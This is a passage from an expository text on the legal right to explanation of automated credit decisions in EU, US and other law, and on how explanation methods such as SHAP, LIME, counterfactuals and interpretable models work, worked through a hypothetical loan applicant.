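When CK challenged this refusal, a Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

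The court had good reason to want a check. The information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profile it had actually used treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The agency seems to have explained some other result to her.

#### What the agency had to explain

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their views and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The judges used Recital 71 to support this reading, although the recital imposes no duty by itself.

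The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in Dutch and Portuguese, relevance in Romanian, and importance in Spanish and Polish. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that companies have a broad duty to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result. In effect, the law requires explanations to be faithful. A plausible story about CK's credit standing would not be enough if the agency had calculated her score another way.

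The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so the CJEU held that a company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail. The company may still disclose its formula as well. Ana's three-term sum is simple, and a lender that printed it with a sentence about each term would probably comply.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release about the ruling, it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The judges thus recommend a counterfactual explanation but do not require one in every case.

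A short explanation is easier to understand than the expert's long list, but harder to check. CK could have read a clear account of her good credit standing without being able to discover that it was false. The expert's formula and lists of scores would have helped her find out only if she could do the calculations or pay someone to do them.

#### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their personal data when that access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

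This procedure could also help detect false explanations. An authority that has the secret formula can run the customer's data through it and compare the result with what the company told her, but only if it has the staff and expertise.

### What SCHUFA still has to tell OQ

OQ's case returned to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which ruled in late 2025. PPC Land, a news site on marketing and technology law, reports that she applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of her missing payments.

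The court held that SCHUFA's general description of its method was not enough. SCHUFA had to say which of OQ's data it had used and why those data help to predict whether someone will repay. It also had to say whether information about her neighbourhood had affected her score, rank the factors by their influence, and explain how changes in them would alter the score. According to PPC Land, it could withhold the exact weights, how the factors interact, and the comparison groups behind the statistics. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, confirms that SCHUFA does not have to disclose its algorithm but must give an account specific to OQ.

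The Wiesbaden court went further than the CJEU, particularly in asking why the factors are predictive. Its ruling partly addresses Selbst and Barocas's complaint that people can understand a model's arithmetic without seeing any sense in it. But SCHUFA could answer that people with a certain characteristic have defaulted more often, which describes a statistical relationship without explaining its cause.

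SCHUFA had also weakened its own claim to secrecy. In April 2025 it announced a new score that consumers could calculate themselves, based on twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. The judges saw no plausible reason to protect the details of the old score when the company was about to publish those of the new one. An agency that had made no such announcement might have a stronger case. Other German courts disagreed in 2025 about whether credit agencies must reveal each factor's weight.

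OQ had waited more than seven years by the time the court ruled. The court ordered the data protection commissioner of Hesse to take action against SCHUFA and let him choose how. It did not order SCHUFA to send her an explanation, and it permitted appeals.

### Proving that a score decided something

Some people who want an explanation can't show that a score was ever used against them. In April 2019, a mail-order company looked up the credit score of a man in Austria to check whether to let him pay by invoice or in instalments. In 2021, he asked the credit agency to explain its scoring. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for him because retailers generally rely heavily on the agency's scores. In June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set that ruling aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a decision about him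 based on the score. The mere possibility that a score could harm someone is not enough.

*Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025), a German ruling on credit scores, puts the burden of proof on the person who wants the explanation. That person has to show that the score influenced a specific decision, and a refusal alone is not enough to show this.

These courts have a point, since Article 15 refers to automated decision-making and it is hard to explain a decision that was never made. But the retailer and the agency hold the evidence. A customer who sees only that she can no longer pay by invoice can't know whether her score was the reason. OQ was better placed, because TeamBank told the authority that it requested a SCHUFA score for every loan application. A regulator can obtain an admission like that much more easily than a customer can.

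The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. The proposal would list the situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions, and would clarify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would help Ana's lender, because she can currently argue that the automated refusal wasn't necessary when a person could have decided her application. PPC Land noted that the proposal needed legislative approval and that changes could take years to take effect. The amendments to the EU's AI Act that became law in July 2026 are separate and don't change Article 22.

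### The right in the AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 also contains a right to explanation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then request an explanation from the deployer, which is the organisation using the system and not necessarily the company that built it. The deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

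Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, confirms that Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 86 applies whether or not a person made the final decision. If a loan officer considers Ana's score along with other evidence and turns her down, the lender could argue that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply because the decision was not solely automated, but this would be no defence under Article 86.

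The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so the GDPR comes first for a fully automated refusal. Ana's formula also may not count as an AI system, which the act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. If a credit officer chose the weights, the formula probably falls outside this definition because the computer only carries out his rules. The case for including it is stronger if the weights came from training.

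#### Whether people can use it yet

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed much of the act. For Annex III systems, it moved the start of Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of the companies that build and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation neither amends nor postpones it. The law firm Steptoe also reads the regulation as leaving start dates unchanged for duties it doesn't specifically address. Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since August 2026.

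But a lender would have two defences. First, Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Ana could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The second defence, which is stronger, relies on the new wording of Article 111. If a high-risk system was already in service before Chapter III takes effect, the act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design later changes significantly. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, every credit-scoring system now in use predates it. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole act, including Article 86, so it could protect a lender for as long as the system's design does not change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

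Ana could reply that the exemption has a narrower purpose. According to the Act's preamble, companies should be able to keep selling and using an existing design without further certification. A lender doesn't need to redesign or certify anything to tell Ana how it used her score. This argument is reasonable, but it conflicts with the plain wording of Article 111. Although Article 86 formally applies, Ana can't rely on it much until a court accepts her argument.

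She has a more dependable right under the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of whether she can repay is even partly automated, she can demand human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before machine learning became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Congress amended it in 1976, entitles a rejected applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. It must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application,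 and either include the reasons or tell her that she can request them.

The official commentary to Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that a lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A lender could therefore list "length of residence" without saying whether Ana had lived at her address for too short a time or why that made her a worse risk.

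The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, addressed algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse itself on the grounds that its model is too complex to understand. If the lender uses a post hoc explanation to find the reasons, it must be able to validate the explanation's accuracy, which the bureau warned may be impossible for some models. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is different.

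The bureau uses circulars to explain how it interprets the law, and its leaders can withdraw them. In May 2025 they withdrew 67 guidance documents, saying the bureau should issue guidance only where necessary. Lenders must still give specific principal reasons, because that requirement comes from the statute and Regulation B rather than from any circular. But a change of policy can affect how hard the bureau presses lenders to prove that their stated reasons are the real ones.

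### Newer laws elsewhere

Several other places have passed laws on automated decisions:

| Law | What it offers people | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI law (2024) | The principal reasons for an adverse decision, how far AI contributed to it, a chance to correct data, and an appeal | Legislators moved its start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes |
| California's privacy regulations (2025) | On request, the logic of the system and how the business used its output | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
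| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about significant automated decisions, and a chance to comment, contest them and obtain human intervention | These provisions took effect in February 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An explanation of the result and the main criteria for it, as far as this is technically feasible | In force since January 2026 |

Colorado's law, as originally written in 2024, came closest to a general duty to explain, covering jobs and housing as well as credit. Legislators kept working on a narrower replacement, so the 2024 text is a better guide to what they were once willing to require than to what businesses in Colorado must do now.

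California's rules cover loan decisions, but they would do little for most people in Ana's position because the privacy act they implement exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. That data includes much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant.

British companies may now make most significant decisions automatically as long as they provide the safeguards, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR forbids such decisions unless an exception applies. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but do not have to follow it.

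South Korea's rule differs most from the CFPB's 2022 position. If engineers can't work out why a model refused someone credit, a Korean lender may owe that person less of an explanation, whereas the CFPB's view was that an American lender would be breaking the law. The Korean rule doesn't require lenders to give explanations they can't produce, but it also gives them less reason to choose a model they can explain.

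### Two notices for Ana

Suppose the missed payment in Ana's file came from a credit agency and really belongs to her namesake. If she asks the lender for an explanation under the GDPR, this answer would probably satisfy the CJEU and meet most of what the Wiesbaden court required:

> Our computer refused your application without human involvement. It used your income (€40,000), the length of your credit history (three years) and one missed payment, which a credit agency reported to us. You scored 15 points, and we lend at 30. The missed payment had the most influence and took 15 points off your score. Your short credit history came second and your income third, compared with our average applicant. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 30 and we would have granted the loan. We would also have granted it, despite the missed payment, if you had had an income of €65,000 or ten and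 a half years of credit history. We use these factors because, among our past borrowers, people with lower incomes, shorter histories or missed payments defaulted more often. You can tell us if any of this information is wrong, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

An American lender could send her something much shorter:

> We have refused your application for credit. Our principal reasons are: delinquent past credit obligations, limited credit experience, and income insufficient for the amount requested. We used a report from a credit agency, whose name and address are below. The agency did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You have 60 days to request a free copy of the report, and you can dispute any inaccurate information with the agency. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants. The name and address of the agency that enforces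 this law are below.

The American notice doesn't include Ana's score, the cut-off or the fact that the missed payment alone made the difference. The lender also has some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. But she would learn from the notice that somebody had reported a missed payment, and where to get the report. Since she knows she has never missed one, this may be enough for her to find the mistake.

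The European answer is more useful if her file is correct and she wants to know what would get her a loan. It also gives her more to dispute, such as the 15 points for a single missed payment. However, she has to ask for it, and the lender normally has a month to reply. The consumer credit directive partly makes up for this by requiring lenders to tell people when a refusal was based on automated processing and how to contest it.

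If the lender used a model with thousands of interacting features instead of this formula, the law would still require it to state the true reasons, so the lender would need a way to find them.

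## How explanation methods work, shown on one loan refusal

Some post hoc methods divide a model's result among its features, and others look for changes to the features that would reverse the result. Engineers can instead build an interpretable model, which doesn't need these methods. Ana's three-term formula illustrates the methods well because anyone can check the results by hand.

### SHAP

Multiplying each weight by Ana's own value, as Kim and Routledge do, wrongly makes her income look like the biggest factor in her refusal. SHAP avoids this by comparing her with a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed it to divide the gap between one person's result and the average result among the features. For a weighted sum whose features vary independently, each feature's share is

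share = weight × (person's value − average value)

| Feature | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 × (40 − 50) | −6 |
| Credit history | 2 × (3 − 8) | −10 |
| Missed payments | −15 × (1 − 0.2) | −12 |
| Total | 15 − 43 | −28 |

All three features now count against Ana. Her missed payment counts for −12 points instead of −15 because the average applicant, with 0.2 missed payments, already loses 3. The units no longer matter either. If income is measured in tens of thousands of euros, its share is still 6 × (4 − 5) = −6.

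American regulators suggested nearly the same calculation in 1985. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that, under the official commentary to Regulation B, lenders can find their principal reasons by looking for the factors on which an applicant scored furthest below average. They can use the average of all applicants or of those who barely passed. Suppose the applicants who barely passed had an average income of €48,000, three years of credit history and 0.2 missed payments. Compared with them, Ana's shares are −4.8 for income, 0 for credit history and −12 for missed payments. Her short credit history, which came second in the comparison with all applicants, is no longer on the list. The commentary would support either including it in her letter or leaving it out.

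In most complex models, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so a single multiplication can't give its contribution. SHAP then uses a rule from game theory named after Lloyd Shapley. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with two friends, Alice and Bob, who share a taxi for $20. Alice has the better customer rating. If she books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. The rule averages each person's cost over the two orders, so Alice should pay $7.50 and Bob $12.50.

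SHAP treats features like passengers. The computer starts with the baseline applicant, switches the features to Ana's values one at a time, and records how far the result moves at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features the computer has already switched, |S| is the size of that set, and f(S) is the result with those features at Ana's values and the others at the baseline. The sum covers every set S that does not include i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In Ana's formula, switching her income lowers the score by 6 points whichever features come before it, so the average over all six orders is also −6.

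Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive way of dividing up the result has all three of the following properties, which they consider desirable. The shares account for the whole result, a feature that is missing from the input gets nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share does not fall. But the proof only applies once somebody has decided what it means to leave a feature out, so the lender can't use it to choose a baseline.

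That decision can also affect which features appear in the explanation. Suppose the lender's file records Ana's age, which the formula ignores. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the expected score for someone who shares Ana's values for the features in S. Young people tend to have short credit histories, so learning that Ana is 24 lowers the expected score, and age gets a negative share although it played no part in the calculation. Engineers can prevent this by treating the features as independent, but the computer then averages over combinations that hardly exist, such as a 24-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The number of sets of features also doubles with each extra feature and passes a billion at 30, so engineers often estimate the shares from a sample.

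### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which approximates a complex model near one person with a simple one. For Ana, it would work like this:

1. The computer makes many altered copies of her application, for example with an income of €38,000 or four years of credit history.
2. It runs each copy through the lender's model.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to Ana's real application. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ is a width that the engineer chooses. A small σ means that only very similar copies count.
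4. It fits a weighted sum with a limited number of features to the results, and reports the coefficients.

In symbols, the computer looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, π(z) is its weight, f is the lender's model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. With text, the copies are versions of a document with some words removed. With images, they have some patches greyed out.

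If the engineer applies LIME to Ana's score, changing the numbers directly and allowing all three features, it recovers the lender's weights of 0.6, 2 and −15. Each weight is a slope, the number of points Ana would gain or lose for one extra unit of that feature, so the weights differ from the SHAP shares even though both are correct. If the engineer instead applies LIME to the decision and keeps the copies so close to Ana that the lender would refuse them all, every coefficient is zero.

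For a curved model, the coefficients also change from person to person, because a straight line that touches a curve fits well only near the point where they touch. This is part of why Babic and colleagues call such explanations rationalisations. That seems too harsh for a model that treats income differently at €20,000 and €200,000, because applicants with those incomes should then get different explanations. The criticism is stronger if the lender presents one applicant's coefficients as its general rule.

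Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model behaves very irregularly even for cases close to the applicant's, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They also expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to the random choice of copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds that this randomness adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

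An approximate explanation can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on messages it hadn't seen. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An engineer can tell from this, without exact coefficients, that the program won't work elsewhere, but a borrower deciding what to dispute needs more precision.

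### Counterfactual explanations

Ana may care less about her shares than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people the smallest change to their data that would have produced a different result. They think this can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time, without having to learn how the model works.

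To find such a change, the computer leaves the model as it is and alters the applicant. It searches for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the altered applicant's result, y′ is the desired result, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The number λ sets the weight given to reaching the desired result, and the computer raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

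For Ana, as in the European notice, a single change would be enough: no missed payment, an income of €65,000 or 10.5 years of credit history. To say which of these is the smallest change, someone has to compare euros with years. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is a measure of how much applicants typically differ, and adding up the results:

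d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

If this deviation is €10,000 for income and four years for credit history, raising Ana's income by €25,000 is a change of 2.5 units, and adding 7.5 years of history is a change of about 1.9. The computer would select the added history because it is the smaller change. At a lender whose applicants' incomes vary twice as much, the income change would be 1.25 units, and the computer would select that instead.

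The measure fails for missed payments. The average is 0.2, so at least 80% of applicants have none, and the median absolute deviation is zero. The measure would require dividing by that zero, so the lender has to choose another scale for missed payments, the feature that counted most against Ana.

This measure adds up plain differences, which tends to produce changes to only a few features. If the lender squared the differences before adding them, and kept the missed payment unchanged, the nearest successful applicant would have an income of €49,000 and 7.8 years of history. That explanation is also correct, but it gives Ana two things to work on instead of one.

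The choice of distance made a large difference in an experiment by Wachter and colleagues. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Using squared differences on the original scales, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6 to get an average prediction. When the researchers adjusted for how much each feature varies, the student would have needed 2.9 and 34.1. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network predicted lower grades for them because of their race. However, race may still have affected a decision even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

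#### What the lender has to choose

Barocas and colleagues argue that these explanations depend on choices that lenders seldom justify. One is whether to consider what a person can do. If the missed payment belongs to her namesake, Ana can ask for a correction now. If it is her own, she can't undo it, so "no missed payment" is useless as advice even though it is true as an explanation. She also can't add 7.5 years to her credit history without waiting that long.

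Another problem is that actions rarely change only one feature. Barocas and colleagues imagine a lender that considers both income and length of employment. It tells an applicant to earn more, so he takes a better-paid job. This resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses him again. If he had stayed and waited for a raise, both features would have improved, and a smaller increase in income would have been enough. Similarly, Ana's credit history will grow while her salary does. In four years, an income of €52,000 would get her the loan even with the missed payment, so the figure of €65,000 would make her prospects look worse than they are.

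The lender also doesn't know what else matters to her. Someone who follows advice to stay in a job could miss out on better health insurance elsewhere. The lender could give better advice if it knew more about applicants' lives, but Barocas and colleagues note that applicants would have to give up their privacy. They also warn that a lender could choose advice that benefits itself, such as suggesting changes that would qualify someone for a loan at a profitably high interest rate.

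Giving Ana several counterfactuals would leave more of the choice to her, but it would also disclose more of the model. If she knows that the lender's decision rule uses a weighted sum of these three features, she can work out the entire rule from the three single changes, because three points determine a plane. Barocas and colleagues expect lenders that want to keep their models secret to resist this.

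Finally, the lender may retrain its model before Ana makes the change. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change it describes gets the loan. This would make the advice much more valuable to Ana, but the lender would sometimes have to lend to people it now expects to default, and it might respond by setting more cautious targets.

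### Interpretable models and the price in accuracy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prefers interpretable models to these methods. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it doesn't need a separate explanation.

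Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the American courts' program for assessing defendants, which uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or if the person has more than three. A computer found the list by minimising

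share of past cases it gets wrong + c × number of rules

If c is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short lists also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if court staff mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the defendants will have at least one error in their data.

The comparison shows that a simple public model can match a secret one, but it doesn't show that simple models can match the best complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would itself be interpretable if its owner published it. She calls it a myth that simple models necessarily perform worse than complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The engineers gained much more by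 understanding the results and correcting the data.

#### Tables of data

Much of the later evidence concerns additive models, which replace each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(credit history) + f₃(missed payments)

The second missed payment can then count against the applicant more than the first, but a person can still look at each curve separately. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on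 larger datasets and those with more features.

Doohan and colleagues searched for papers only up to November 2024, and most of the networks they found had a standard, older design. The strongest competitors are now foundation models for tables, which developers train before the models see a particular lender's data. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on the 51 datasets in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that researchers keep updating with new models. Foundation models take the top eight places, and the three linear models come 33rd, 36th and 37th. The ranking measures how often one method beats another, not by how much, and it includes no additive models. So it is good evidence that a weighted sum like Ana's usually loses some accuracy, but it doesn't show that a lender would lose much or that an additive model would do equally badly.

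*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites an older estimate of the loss for credit, from a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combinations of models gained 3 to 5 points of AUC. AUC is the chance that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of borrowers, one who repaid and one who defaulted. A gain of 4 points means ranking four more pairs in every hundred correctly. That is worth money to a lender with thousands of customers, and it could mean loans for some people whom a simpler model would wrongly refuse. Regulated consumer lenders still mostly use logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), credit-scoring researchers increasingly combine many decision trees and explain the results with SHAP.

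No single interpretable model suits every lender. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no and similar classifications. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when results depend on combinations of many features. An interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) performed almost as well as black-box models in its developers' own tests.

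Additive models can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that their curves are often too jagged for people to interpret or compare with what experts know. If Ana's score rose at €41,000, fell at €42,000 and rose again at €43,000, she could see the curve and still not understand it. Koike restricts the model to a small number of smooth hills and valleys, each depending on at most two features. On six datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as standard additive models.

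Rudin's proposal suits this mixed evidence. It would require organisations that use a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. A lender that claims to need a black box would then have to show how many mistakes the black box avoids. Rudin also suggests a stricter rule that would ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

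#### Text and images

Ana's lender uses data in a table, whereas an employer that has a computer read CVs needs a model that can handle text. Babic and colleagues doubt that simple models can replace complex ones for text, and they add that in some cases an equally accurate simple model may not exist. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) would rather face the loss of accuracy from using a simpler model openly than pretend that post hoc explanations avoid it.

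Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, and claims only that engineers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. This claim is much weaker than the one about tables, and it doesn't specify how much of the model a person could follow. The usual post hoc method for images highlights the areas that influenced the result. Rudin shows a picture of a husky in which the highlighted areas look essentially the same whether the label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the highlights for "Siberian husky" might think the computer had recognised the dog for sensible reasons.

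### A second model, with several correct answers

Now suppose the lender replaces its formula with a rule that refuses anyone who earns less than €45,000 or has missed any payment. Ana earns €40,000 and has missed one payment, so she fails on both counts. Let 1 stand for a loan and 0 for a refusal.

To apply SHAP, the lender could compare Ana with an approved applicant who earns €50,000 and has missed no payments. If the computer switches income to Ana's value first, the result falls from 1 (approved) to 0 (refused), and switching the missed payment afterwards changes nothing. In the other order, the missed payment causes the whole fall and income changes nothing. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so each feature's share is the average of −1 and 0, or −0.5.

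The lender could also compare Ana with a refused applicant who earns €50,000 and has missed one payment. The result is 0 for both applicants and stays at 0 as their features are swapped, so both shares are 0. LIME also gives 0 for both features if the engineer chooses a narrow enough neighbourhood, because small changes to Ana's application don't change the refusal. The counterfactual explanation is that she needs an income of at least €45,000 and no missed payments.

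| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much did each feature contribute to the difference between Ana and the approved applicant? | Income −0.5, missed payment −0.5 |
| How much did each contribute to the difference between Ana and the refused applicant? | 0 and 0 |
| Would a small change to her application alter the result? | No, so both slopes are 0 |
| What is the least she would have to change to get the loan? | Both her income and the missed payment |

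All these answers are correct, but Ana could easily misread them. If she corrected only the missed payment, she would still be refused because her income is too low, yet a share of −0.5 seems to mean that the correction would get her halfway to a loan. Either feature was enough to refuse her, but the zeros seem to mean that neither mattered. Taylor's difference makers have the same problem, since neither feature made the difference on its own.

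Each method's result also depends on how it is set up. If the lender uses all applicants as the SHAP baseline and approves 60% of them, each share becomes −0.3. If the engineer widens the LIME neighbourhood to include the approved applicant, the coefficients are no longer zero, but the fitted sum wrongly predicts that fixing one problem would improve Ana's chances.

Babic and Cohen criticize post hoc explanations for not being unique. In this example, the answers differ because the questions do, so the disagreement alone doesn't prove that any of them is unfaithful. The danger is that the lender chooses the question and doesn't tell Ana which one it chose. Without manipulating the method, it could compare her with the refused applicant and truthfully report that her missed payment contributed nothing. She would then have no reason to look for her namesake's entry in her file. If the lender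 told her the rule, which takes one sentence, she could work out every answer in the table herself.

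## Proofs and computer tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Ana can check an explanation of her three-term formula by hand, but nobody can do this for a model with thousands of interacting features. Researchers have instead proved theorems about how much explanations can reveal and have run computer tests that compare explanations with what models do.

### Opposite models with the same attribution

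If SHAP gives income a negative share, Ana might conclude that earning more would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the lender may be using a sufficiently flexible model, she can't count on this inference being better than a guess.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it gives the features add up to the difference between the person's result and the average result in the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate effects of the features, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the effects of many small steps from a baseline to the person's data.

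The proof also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes people outside the range of values the question is about. The second is that, for any behavior inside that range, the possible models include one that behaves that way there and follows straight lines outside it. Neural networks of a reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but weighted sums like Ana's formula do not.

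The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose three lenders score applicants on income alone, and half the applicants in the baseline earn €30,000 and the other half €60,000. The scores follow straight lines between the incomes in the table.

| Lender | €30,000 | €35,000 | €40,000 (Ana) | €45,000 | €60,000 | Baseline average | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
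| A | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 76 | 43 | −28 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 66 | 43 | −28 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

Since income is the only feature, a complete method has to assign it the whole difference between Ana's score and the average. Lenders A and B therefore both report a share of −28. But if Ana's income rose to €45,000, her score would go up by 5 points with lender A and down by 5 with lender B. Lender C treats everyone who earns between €35,000 and €45,000 exactly as lender A does, yet it reports a share of 0, which seems to mean that income doesn't matter. The shares depend on how the lenders treat people who earn €30,000 or €60,000, which is irrelevant to Ana's question. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

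In general, suppose Ana uses some rule to infer from the share whether a raise would help her. Let specificity be her chance of being right when a raise would help, and sensitivity her chance of being right when it would not, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever her rule is,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

A theorem about the worst-case model doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues show that even in a very simple family of curved models with one feature, SHAP gives the feature's share the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, made up of five tables (including one of credit applications) and three image collections. They then used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would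 raise the result, and whether the result was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

The theorem doesn't cover some questions. If the model is a weighted sum, all these methods give the right answer. For a small enough change in a feature, a slope does too. Anyone who can run the model can also change a feature and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in a feature moves the result by more than 1%. The test would detect such an effect with a probability of over 90% and give no false alarms.

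The lender can find out whether a raise to €45,000 would help Ana by running the model once with that income. If it instead sends her SHAP shares as advice on what to change, it is using an unreliable method to answer a question it could have answered directly.

### What Ana can infer from one explanation

Even a correct answer about one income may not tell Ana much about other incomes. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues work out which models a person can rule out after receiving an explanation. Ana starts with all the models the lender might be using and discards those that would have given her a different result. She then discards the models that don't fit the explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this second step narrows down how the model could treat other applicants.

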